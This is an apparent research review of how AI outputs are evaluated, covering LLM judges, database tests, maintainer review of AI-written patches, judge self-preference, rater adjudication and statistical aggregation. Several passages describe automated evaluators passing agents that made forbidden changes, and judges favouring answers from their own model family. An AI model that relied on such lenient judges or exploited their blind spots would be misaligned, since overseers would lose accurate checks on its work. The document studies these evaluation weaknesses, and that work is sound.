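The database test failed the agent, but it would have returned the same "fail", with no explanation, if the agent had cancelled the wrong booking or missed a required change. The LLM judge passed the agent. It had the transcript and a log of the agent's actions, but not the airline's policy. A third evaluator was the same judge with the policy added to its prompt.

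The fourth was a simple rule that used no language model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change happened. The task involving the cancelled reservation called for no change, but one happened, so the rule reported a forbidden change. The rule requires someone to record in advance which tasks call for a change, and it cannot check whether an expected change was the right one.

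Across all the conversations, when the judge and the database test disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the test failed, and failed only 17 that the test passed. Because the judge passed about 96% of all conversations, it would agree with the test 53% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 56.2%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.07. The high pass rate also inflates the judge's 98.2% agreement with itself, since two sets of random verdicts at that rate would match about 92% of the time.

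Im weighted the 120 human-labelled conversations to represent the whole set. The database test agreed with the human labels 81.8% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, compared with 76.6% for the simple rule and 58.4% for the judge. Passing every conversation would have agreed 56.8% of the time. On policy compliance, none of the four evaluators did better than calling every conversation compliant.

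The judge passed all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled set, with or without the policy document. It still passed 10 or 11 when Im removed the limit on transcript length, so missing information does not fully explain its errors. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had found fully correct. The policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

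The simple rule also caught all 11, but this was guaranteed because Im counted a forbidden change only where the benchmark expected no change, which is what the rule checks. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data. The database test marked 40 of these as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, and the rule marked 24. The original judge marked between six and nine, depending on its configuration. Most of the errors that the rule missed were changes that the task called for but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

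### How closely LLM judges match people

LLM judges agree with people much more on some tasks than on others. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and had 11 language models repeat the ratings. GPT-4o, the best model overall, had a kappa of 0.84 with human raters when judging which answer better followed an instruction. Its kappa was 0.58 on an adversarial version of that test, 0.01 on the safety of medical answers, and −0.24 on DICES-990, a set of safety ratings for conversations.

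Models sometimes refused to rate sensitive material, and the researchers then substituted a random rating. Random ratings pull kappa towards zero, so refusals may help explain the medical result, but they cannot explain a clearly negative kappa. The human ratings in DICES-990 were also a weak standard. A single rater's agreement with the combined human label was 0.27, compared with 0.74 on a dataset about factual consistency, where GPT-4o reached 0.72. Still, a judge that is no worse than a noisy rater should not have a kappa below zero.

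On graded scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also detect, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the gap. On DICES-350, which has separate expert and crowd-worker ratings, GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with both groups (−0.20 and −0.22).

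These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may well score higher. The variation between tasks is the more lasting finding, because a judge's success on one task is poor evidence about another. One of the better results comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026), which used an LLM judge to decide whether one code change had fixed a problem in an earlier one. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.77. The question was narrow and factual, and the answer could be found in the code.

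LLM judges also do better where people agree with each other. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built a dataset called UPHELD from conversations written by professional script writers. They cut each conversation off at every turn, had language models write the next turn, and asked five people to compare it with the writer's own. The raters scored how similar the two turns were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.33.

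The researchers then grouped the results by how many of the five raters had chosen the same score, and measured how often an LLM judge agreed with the raters' most common score.

| Raters who agreed | Judge on a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. Difficulty is probably part of the explanation, but so is the unreliability of the labels. When only two of five people chose the winning score, another five might easily have produced a different winner, and no judge could match such a label reliably. Human agreement was highest on random replies and paraphrases of the writer's own words, which the researchers had added as checks. A team that validates its judge on many obvious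 cases like these will get a high agreement figure that is little evidence of how the judge performs on contested cases. Even where all five people agreed, the judge on the five-point scale matched them less than two-thirds of the time.

A simple measure of text similarity correlated better with the human content scores (0.58) than any of the LLM judges did (0.23 to 0.40). The comparison is uneven because the similarity measure used the writer's own turn as a reference, while Subasic and colleagues describe their judges as working without one. But the judges did even worse when the researchers gave them the human raters' instructions.

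LLM judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores were highly reliable on every scale, and so were the models', but the two sets of averages agreed less well with each other. Their agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. On open-ended tasks, the same model's scores could also shift when only the scale changed. Results from LLM judges that used different scales may therefore not be comparable, even after conversion to percentages.

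### Software tests and software maintainers

Automatic tests are repeatable and cheap to run, but they check only what their writers thought to include. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with human review of AI-written software. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

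Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one did not do what the task required. METR's staff estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of the tasks from scratch. The agent had done useful work, but four submissions are a small sample, and the reviewers do not decide what goes into these projects.

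A follow-up, METR (2026), dealt with both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for three projects. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

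METR mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier in with the models' patches, and the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

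The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% figure. The gap is too large for these problems to explain. It also appeared in all three projects and was about as large when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

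Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were because the patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other working solutions. This seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 problems and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected valid work. Whether a test is more lenient or stricter than people depends on what it checks. In METR's study the automatic test was more lenient, while in Im's the database test was somewhat stricter.

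Maintainers also approve changes that later need fixing. Barnett followed 6,774 AI-written changes accepted into popular projects and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects.

METR also found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, took METR's acceptance rates to mean that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR's study is good evidence that passing tests overstated how usable those models' work was, but it cannot show how large the gap is for models released since.

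### Judges that favour related models

An LLM judge may be tied to the system it scores because the same developer built both or because they learned from similar data. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, and family preference is the same tendency toward answers from its developer's other models. In Im's study, both agents and every judge were OpenAI models, so the study cannot show whether sharing a developer contributed to the judges' leniency.

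Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a "gold" score, meant to reflect the answer's real quality, from the score the judge gave its own answer, and calls the difference the DBG score. This measure is only as reliable as the gold scores, which in this case came from a vote among three other language models.

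In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers, so they did not need a gold score. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No model scored its own answers. The table gives the share of support that each family's answers received, with ties counting as half.

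| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Difference by the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

When judges are compared on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally. The average preference for a judge's own family was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because the other judges also gave Qwen's answers more support and Yi's less.

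Two people who did not know which model had written each answer agreed on the winner, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 pairs. Taking their verdicts into account left the family preference essentially unchanged. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.48), however, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges likely prefer answers from their own model family partly because the text is more predictable to them. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to each token (a word or part of a word) when an answer came from its own family rather than another. Accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The effect resembles the familiarity threat in the accountants' code, but it can arise without any relationship or motive.

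More recent models show the same pattern on medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight judges ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven still did so when the researchers removed the rubric. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names would achieve very little. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

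### How much of this is favouritism

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies mistook LLM judges' uncertainty for bias towards their own answers. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise a right answer, and may then vote for its own wrong answer partly by chance. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. If the judge supports the replacement just as strongly, it has shown no preference for its own answer.

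On a reading-comprehension test, one small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of its vote on average and other models' wrong answers 36.5%, so its votes for its own wrong answers don't show that it favored itself. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

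On a set of open-ended questions, the remaining effect grew with the size of the Qwen model. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers, but the excess was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Developers tend to use their more capable models as judges, so the average across all sizes may understate the problem in practice. However, other language models decided which answers were inferior, and the trend comes from a single model family.

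Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections rather than written answers, so that writing style could not affect the scores. When the judges were not told who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Among selections of equal quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

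This seems to contradict the medical study, in which hiding names made little difference. Both results could hold if judges respond to familiar text as well as explicit claims of authorship. Medical answers show the model's style even without a name, but selections have no style, so only the label can affect their score. A model's name may also be a weaker cue than telling the judge that the work is its own. No experiment has yet tested this explanation on the same material.

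The direction of the bias also varies. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting judges' preferences, found that some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. On one benchmark, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%. A reader therefore cannot correct for a developer's use of its own model as the judge by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

Even a few points can matter when models are close. Awuni and colleagues' average family preference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking that relies on an LLM judge. Answer order was a larger problem in the same study, where swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Researchers can largely cancel the order effect by running both orders, as Awuni and colleagues did, but repeating a comparison with the same judge does not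 reduce its preference for its own family.

Using judges from several model families helps more. Other choices of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the families. Models from different developers can still share errors, so balancing the panel does not make its judges independent of each other.

A judge can be a poor check on related models even if it does not favour them. If two models learned the same false claim, one may produce it and the other may score it as correct. Awuni and colleagues' design cannot distinguish this from a preference for familiar text, and the result is the same for someone relying on the score. A developer that evaluates its system with a related judge is most likely to miss the errors the two models share, and a second run with the same judge would probably miss them again.

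## What discussion, calibration and adjudication change

Human labels are the usual check on automatic evaluators, so it matters how people who disagree arrive at a single label. Most teams follow some version of this procedure:

1. Two or more raters score the same outputs separately.
2. The team measures their agreement on each question in the rubric.
3. The raters meet to compare how they read the questions on which agreement was low.
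4. They revise the rubric.
5. They score again, still separately.
6. They adjudicate the items on which they still differ.

Agreement among raters usually rises during discussion, calibration and adjudication. The raters may have corrected their mistakes, but a revised rubric may also have made the question easier, or one rater may have given in to another.

### Two annotators and 120 conversations

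In a study of customer-service agents, Im followed all six steps and published figures for each round. The two annotators practised on one conversation from outside the sample, and Im then froze the rubric. When the annotators labelled the 120 conversations separately, they agreed least on whether the agent had followed the policy.

| Question | Round | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
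| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 1 | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Was it right to change the data or leave it alone? | 1 | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |
| Did it keep to the policy? | 1 | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it keep to the policy? | 2 | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |

Im had decided in advance to hold only one meeting and one repeat round, which removed the temptation to keep repeating rounds until the agreement looked respectable. At the meeting, the annotators decided to judge policy compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that made a misstep and then corrected it would now count as compliant. Both annotators then answered the compliance question again for all 120 conversations.

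Raw agreement rose by nine points after the meeting, but kappa barely changed. Both annotators called more conversations compliant in the second round, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%. Their agreement exceeded chance by 0.16 out of a possible 0.51 in the first round and by 0.11 out of a possible 0.37 in the second. AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, nearly doubled. Raw agreement and AC1 alone would have made the meeting look like a clear success.

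These figures imply that, in the second round, the annotators agreed that 76 conversations were compliant and 13 were non-compliant, and disagreed on 31. At least one annotator saw a violation in 44 conversations, but both saw one in fewer than a third of those.

The new criterion also left out part of the original question. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agent's changes to the data broke the policy even though the database ended in the correct state. A criterion based only on the end of the conversation would probably miss most of these violations.

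The annotators still had to adjudicate 80 of their 360 labels: 31 on policy compliance, 30 on changes to the data and 19 on the task. On policy compliance, the figures imply that one annotator had labelled 100 conversations compliant and the other 83, the same number as in the final labels. If the annotators changed only the disputed labels, the stricter one prevailed in at least 17 of the 31 disputes and possibly in all of them. That annotator may have had the better arguments, which readers can check because Im released both sets of original labels and a written justification for each decision.

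The adjudication meeting also added a rule that if a customer had fully confirmed a request and then ended the conversation, the agent should still have carried it out. The annotators applied this rule to seven conversations. Because the rule was added after the last independent round, nobody knows whether two people working separately would apply it the same way.

Im then repeated the comparison of automatic evaluators using only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently. The main results on task handling and data changes held up, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im does not rank them on that question. This check is useful for any study with adjudicated labels, although excluding the disputed items removes many of the hardest ones.

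### Standards written before the labelling

Im's annotators settled their criterion after disagreeing. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tries to settle most such questions before labelling starts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* and test it on AI answers about the news. They all list the company as an affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

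The company first interviews senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, who look at the same AI outputs and explain how they would judge them. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and refines the wording using concrete examples. Other experts then label outputs separately. When their labels differ, a senior expert decides. If one standard keeps causing disputes, the company rewrites it.

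Goldfarb and colleagues accept that some disputes arise from deep differences between reasonable experts, not from wording. They call this "reasonable pluralism". In these cases, a larger group of experts considers the item under the same guidelines and decides by majority vote if it cannot agree.

To test the standards, two experts labelled items the company had not used to calibrate its LLM judge. The two who labelled sources had not helped write the standards.

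| Standard | Items (approx.) | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 150 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 160 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 150 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Direction of political lean | 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

Agreement on political lean fell below the company's own threshold of 0.67, a result missing from the abstract. The intervals for neutrality and state control also extend well below the threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues give no figure for agreement without the standards, so readers cannot tell how much the method raised agreement.

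An LLM judge built with expert guidance agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad (kappa 0.79), while two judges that coding agents had designed from a brief task description agreed much less (0.30 and 0.03). Part of this gap was almost inevitable, because the experts' definition of a bad source included informal and commercial content, and the two unguided judges were built without that definition.

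High agreement on these standards shows that experts can apply them consistently, which they could do without thinking the standards are right. Under the neutrality standard, for example, a model that argues one side because the user asked it to is neutral, and a model that refuses has failed. Someone could follow that rule perfectly and still object to it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people may set these standards differently, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. Much of the disagreement about neutrality has probably moved from labelling to writing the standards, where alpha does not measure it.

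### Earlier experiments on discussion

Researchers were testing whether discussion makes raters more accurate well before LLM judges became common. Some of the clearest results come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the MicroTalk system, workers justified their answers and could reconsider after reading a counterargument. *Cicero* (2018) introduced a version in which workers argued back and forth over several turns. On a task about the relations expressed in a sentence, this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single exchange. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

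When a task has a correct answer, a worker who has spotted it can explain it to another who missed it. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied discussion on one objective task and one subjective task, and found that it can make answers more accurate. Whether workers could resolve a dispute depended on how much they disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

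In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, then adjudicated their differences. Working alone, they had caught 74.6%, 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were positive under the adjudicated grades. They had raised very few false alarms, with specificity of at least 99.1%.

The same three specialists produced the adjudicated grades, so these figures measure how far each specialist's first opinion was from the group's final one, not how often the group was right. Still, the errors were lopsided in a way that is consistent with specialists overlooking signs of disease, which a colleague can point out in discussion. The study also shows that summary figures can mislead. The first specialist's kappa with the adjudicated grades was 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale,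 although this specialist had missed a quarter of the positive cases.

### Agreement can rise without a discussion

People who never speak to each other also converge when they review earlier answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave non-experts three tasks, with about five people for most items. The participants then saw each item again with an earlier answer, either their own or another person's, and could keep or change it.

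| Task | Alpha, first pass | Alpha, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the rating behind a film review | 0.819 | 0.892 |
| Matching a maths answer to the reasoning behind it | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Answering questions about the order of events | 0.529 | 0.560 |

The second-pass figures combine people who revised their own answers with people who revised someone else's, so some of the convergence may come from seeing another person's opinion. Average accuracy on the maths task also rose from 83% to 88%, which suggests that at least part of the convergence came from people correcting mistakes.

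These results make simple before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. If agreement rises after a calibration session, some of the rise might come just from the raters taking a second look. A team could measure this by having another group rescore the same items without a meeting. Im had no such group, and the criterion changed between rounds, so the nine-point rise in raw agreement could have come from the new criterion, the discussion or the second look.

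A revised rubric can also look better than it is if the team tests it on the items that prompted the revision. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, studied chatbots that teachers had set up for their classes. Two researchers and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 58 exchanges on four criteria. The researchers then revised the rubric and the model's instructions where agreement was low, and had the model score the same 58 exchanges again. Overall weighted kappa rose from 0.806 to 0.883. Kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.832 on whether a chatbot had kept to the personality and tone its teacher had chosen.

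The revision probably helped. Agreement on how well the chatbots responded to the user's message had been high from the start and stayed at 0.903, so rescoring alone does not seem to have produced the gains. But a team can remove almost any known disagreement by adding wording that fits the case. Riahi and colleagues applied the revised rubric to their full dataset without first measuring agreement on new exchanges, so 0.883 may be too high. Forum AI's test was better because it used fresh items.

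### Panels of language models

Language models reach agreement much more easily than people do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models label financial, legal and biomedical texts. When the models disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and labelled the item again. After two rounds, agreement was nearly perfect and fewer than 10 items remained in dispute.

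Accuracy also rose, but the groups sometimes settled on a wrong answer even when one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether or not it was correct, while the other models changed theirs more often and not always for the better. A group like this can end up adopting the answer of the model least likely to change its label.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that debate reduced disagreement among models even more than in earlier studies, which used models from 2025 or before. A single round removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the convergence came from reconsidering the question and seeing the other models' labels, and the arguments added little. A verification vote corrected errors when it was held before the debate but had no effect when held afterwards. Anyone using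 a panel of models should therefore record their votes before they see each other's answers, because early disagreement is a useful warning that soon disappears.

Simulated discussions are also a poor guide to how people would settle a dispute. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a model that started from that person's answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the real ones, and consensus did not indicate that a group was right.

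### Whether adjudication can settle a difference of values

The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies also had a calibration session, but their agreement was still very low (pooled ICC of 0.27). Jafari and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that more calibration or adjudication would have helped.

If a much longer session had brought the psychiatrists into agreement, their scores might have reflected group conformity rather than three independent professional judgements. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, so adjudication would have required somebody to abandon theirs. Adjudicators also have to assume that discussion can reveal a correct answer, but as one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

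Discussion may lead raters to conform, since groups converge easily, but a team can test for this by having the raters separately score replies that nobody has discussed. If they agree on those, they have learned a common standard rather than just deferring to each other on particular items. Jafari and colleagues did not run a second round, and they acknowledge in their limitations that further calibration might address some of the differences.

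The best reply to the other two arguments is that adjudication can set a rule rather than discover the truth. Rater C, for example, wanted an explicit AI disclaimer, but rater A did not insist on one. A health service could decide that every reply must include one. Both psychiatrists could then check for it without changing their minds about whether it should be compulsory. Im's annotators did something similar when they agreed to judge compliance by the end of the conversation.

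Psychiatry has also tried written criteria. Jafari and colleagues note that its diagnostic manual came about partly because clinicians disagreed about the same patients. In field trials of the manual's fifth edition, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Written criteria evidently don't guarantee agreement, even when clinicians can examine the patient, but they seem to work much better for some conditions than for others. The same is very likely true of criteria for judging chatbot replies. A rule about disclaimers is easy to check, while one about empathy may be almost as hard to apply as the original scale.

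Jafari and colleagues make a stronger argument about what a single label hides. A rule that requires a disclaimer matches rater C's view, while an average of the three scores matches no rater's view. They describe averaging as a policy choice with consequences for patients. For example, strict boundaries may stop people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but may also drive away those who have no other support. Discussion can make that choice explicit, but it cannot show which psychiatrist is right.

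### When to discuss, when to rewrite and when to report the split

Discussion is most useful when one rater may have noticed something another missed, such as a sign of disease in an image or a clause in a policy. Raters should record their scores and reasons before they meet, so that others can later see who changed their mind and why. They can also limit discussion to disputes that affect a decision. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image up to three times, and a senior specialist decided the cases that were still unresolved. The specialists did not adjudicate differences between no disease and mild disease, so that they could concentrate on disease serious enough for a referral.

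Disagreement caused by missing information needs a different remedy. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity, which more context may resolve, from disagreement between people who understand the case but judge it differently. If raters are imagining different users behind the same message, as one of the psychiatrists suspected, a description of the user will probably help more than further discussion. Collecting the full context for every case is often impractical, according to the paper, so it makes sense to start with the disputed ones.

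The rubric needs rewriting when disputes cluster on one question or at the boundary between two scores. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, found a way to locate such problems without having experts label every statement. They had six language models use an early version of a codebook, the written rules for assigning labels, to label 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the statements on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, which a language model used to revise the codebook.

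Models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time with the revised codebook and 57.8% with the codebook that the experts had developed over six months of weekly meetings. The meetings were still useful because they also produced the consensus labels that served as the standard. The experts' codebook may have done worse because they had come to share an understanding that they didn't fully write down, in which case it would have worked better for them than for anyone else. The same can happen with any rubric, so the fairest test uses new outputs and raters who did not help write it.

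If raters have the same facts and a clear question and still disagree, the evaluation should report the split. "Two of three psychiatrists found the reply acceptable, and the third objected to the missing disclaimer" is more useful than an average of 3.3. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so that readers can see which approach led to which score. They also suggest that strong disagreement is a reason for the AI system to act more cautiously or for a human to review the case.

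Deciding whether to release a model may still require a single answer. Someone then has to choose a rule for settling disagreements, and should publish it alongside the original votes. Who chooses also matters, because a developer that writes the rule, or appoints the senior expert who decides disputed cases, can determine which side prevails without changing anyone's score.

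## Statistical methods that keep disagreement in the result

### What averaging can do

The most common rule for settling disagreements is to average the scores, so that individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from R, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies had a pooled single-rater ICC of 0.269. For the average of three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. A reliability of 0.75 would require nine psychiatrists, because eight would reach only 0.746 and nine would reach 0.768. For boundaries and disclaimers, where the single-rater ICC was only 0.087, it would require 32.

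These estimates assume that the extra raters resemble the original ones and that the outputs stay similar. GPT-5's replies caused the most disagreement about boundaries, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.921, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4's, so a panel large enough for one model may be too small for another.

Averages can be fairly reliable even when individual raters barely agree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling sessions between AI systems. On two of the outcomes, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of 15. But only 8 to 10 experts rated each session, and the ICC for an average of that many works out to 0.67 to 0.71. On another outcome, the single-expert ICC was 0.03, and even for an average of 15 it would be only 0.30.

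An average rating is reliable if another group of similar raters would probably reproduce it, but it may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a reply a 2 because it lacks a disclaimer, and the other half would give it a 5. As the panel grows, the average approaches 3.5, a score none of them would give. If three-quarters of the panel insisted on disclaimers, the average would instead approach 2.75. Adding raters makes the average more stable, but whoever recruits them still influences its value.

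### When evaluators share errors

Averaging cancels only the errors that evaluators make independently. Suppose that n evaluators are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them correlate at r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n times the variance of one evaluator's error. With independent evaluators it would be 1/n times as large, so the panel is worth only this many independent evaluators:

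effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only 5/3, or about 1.7, independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation cannot raise this effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

This formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but the correlations mean different things. Spearman-Brown assumes that raters' scores correlate because the outputs differ in quality. Scores also correlate when raters make the same mistakes, and Spearman-Brown treats that correlation as reliability. Distinguishing shared mistakes from differences in quality requires correct answers from another source.

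In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges.

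Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided people. But this explains little of the result, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a different test, in which the models chose the better of two answers. Difficult items also make errors correlate, but difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in accuracy on the sentence pairs.

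Using judges from different developers helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a team using newer judges should measure the correlation again.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests that LLM judges share errors because of overlapping training text, similar architectures, reused prompts and common failures such as hallucination. People can share errors for similar reasons, such as using a rubric that omits a danger, relying on the same documents from a developer, or having the same funder. In such cases r is usually a guess, because measuring it requires known answers.

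A different kind of evidence can therefore be more useful than another judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a procedure that takes a panel's riskiest "accept" verdicts on factual claims and then checks them against evidence.

### Estimating each rater's strictness and errors

LLM judges, like people, can differ mainly in strictness. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four LLM judges rated replies for empathy and helpfulness, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.73 to 0.91 for consistency but only 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement. Correcting for strictness could remove much of that disagreement, but it would help less with safety and relevance, where some consistency ICCs were as low as 0.26.

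In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' errors without knowing the correct answers. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each label for each true label. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the same kind of model to score AI systems. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Assume at first that every rater is nearly always right, and use majority votes to estimate how common each quality level is.
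2. Calculate the probability that each output belongs to each level, given its ratings.
3. Compare each rater's labels with these probabilities to improve the estimate of that rater's confusion matrix. Update the estimate of how common each level is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Give each output partial credit according to its probabilities, and average the credit for each AI system.

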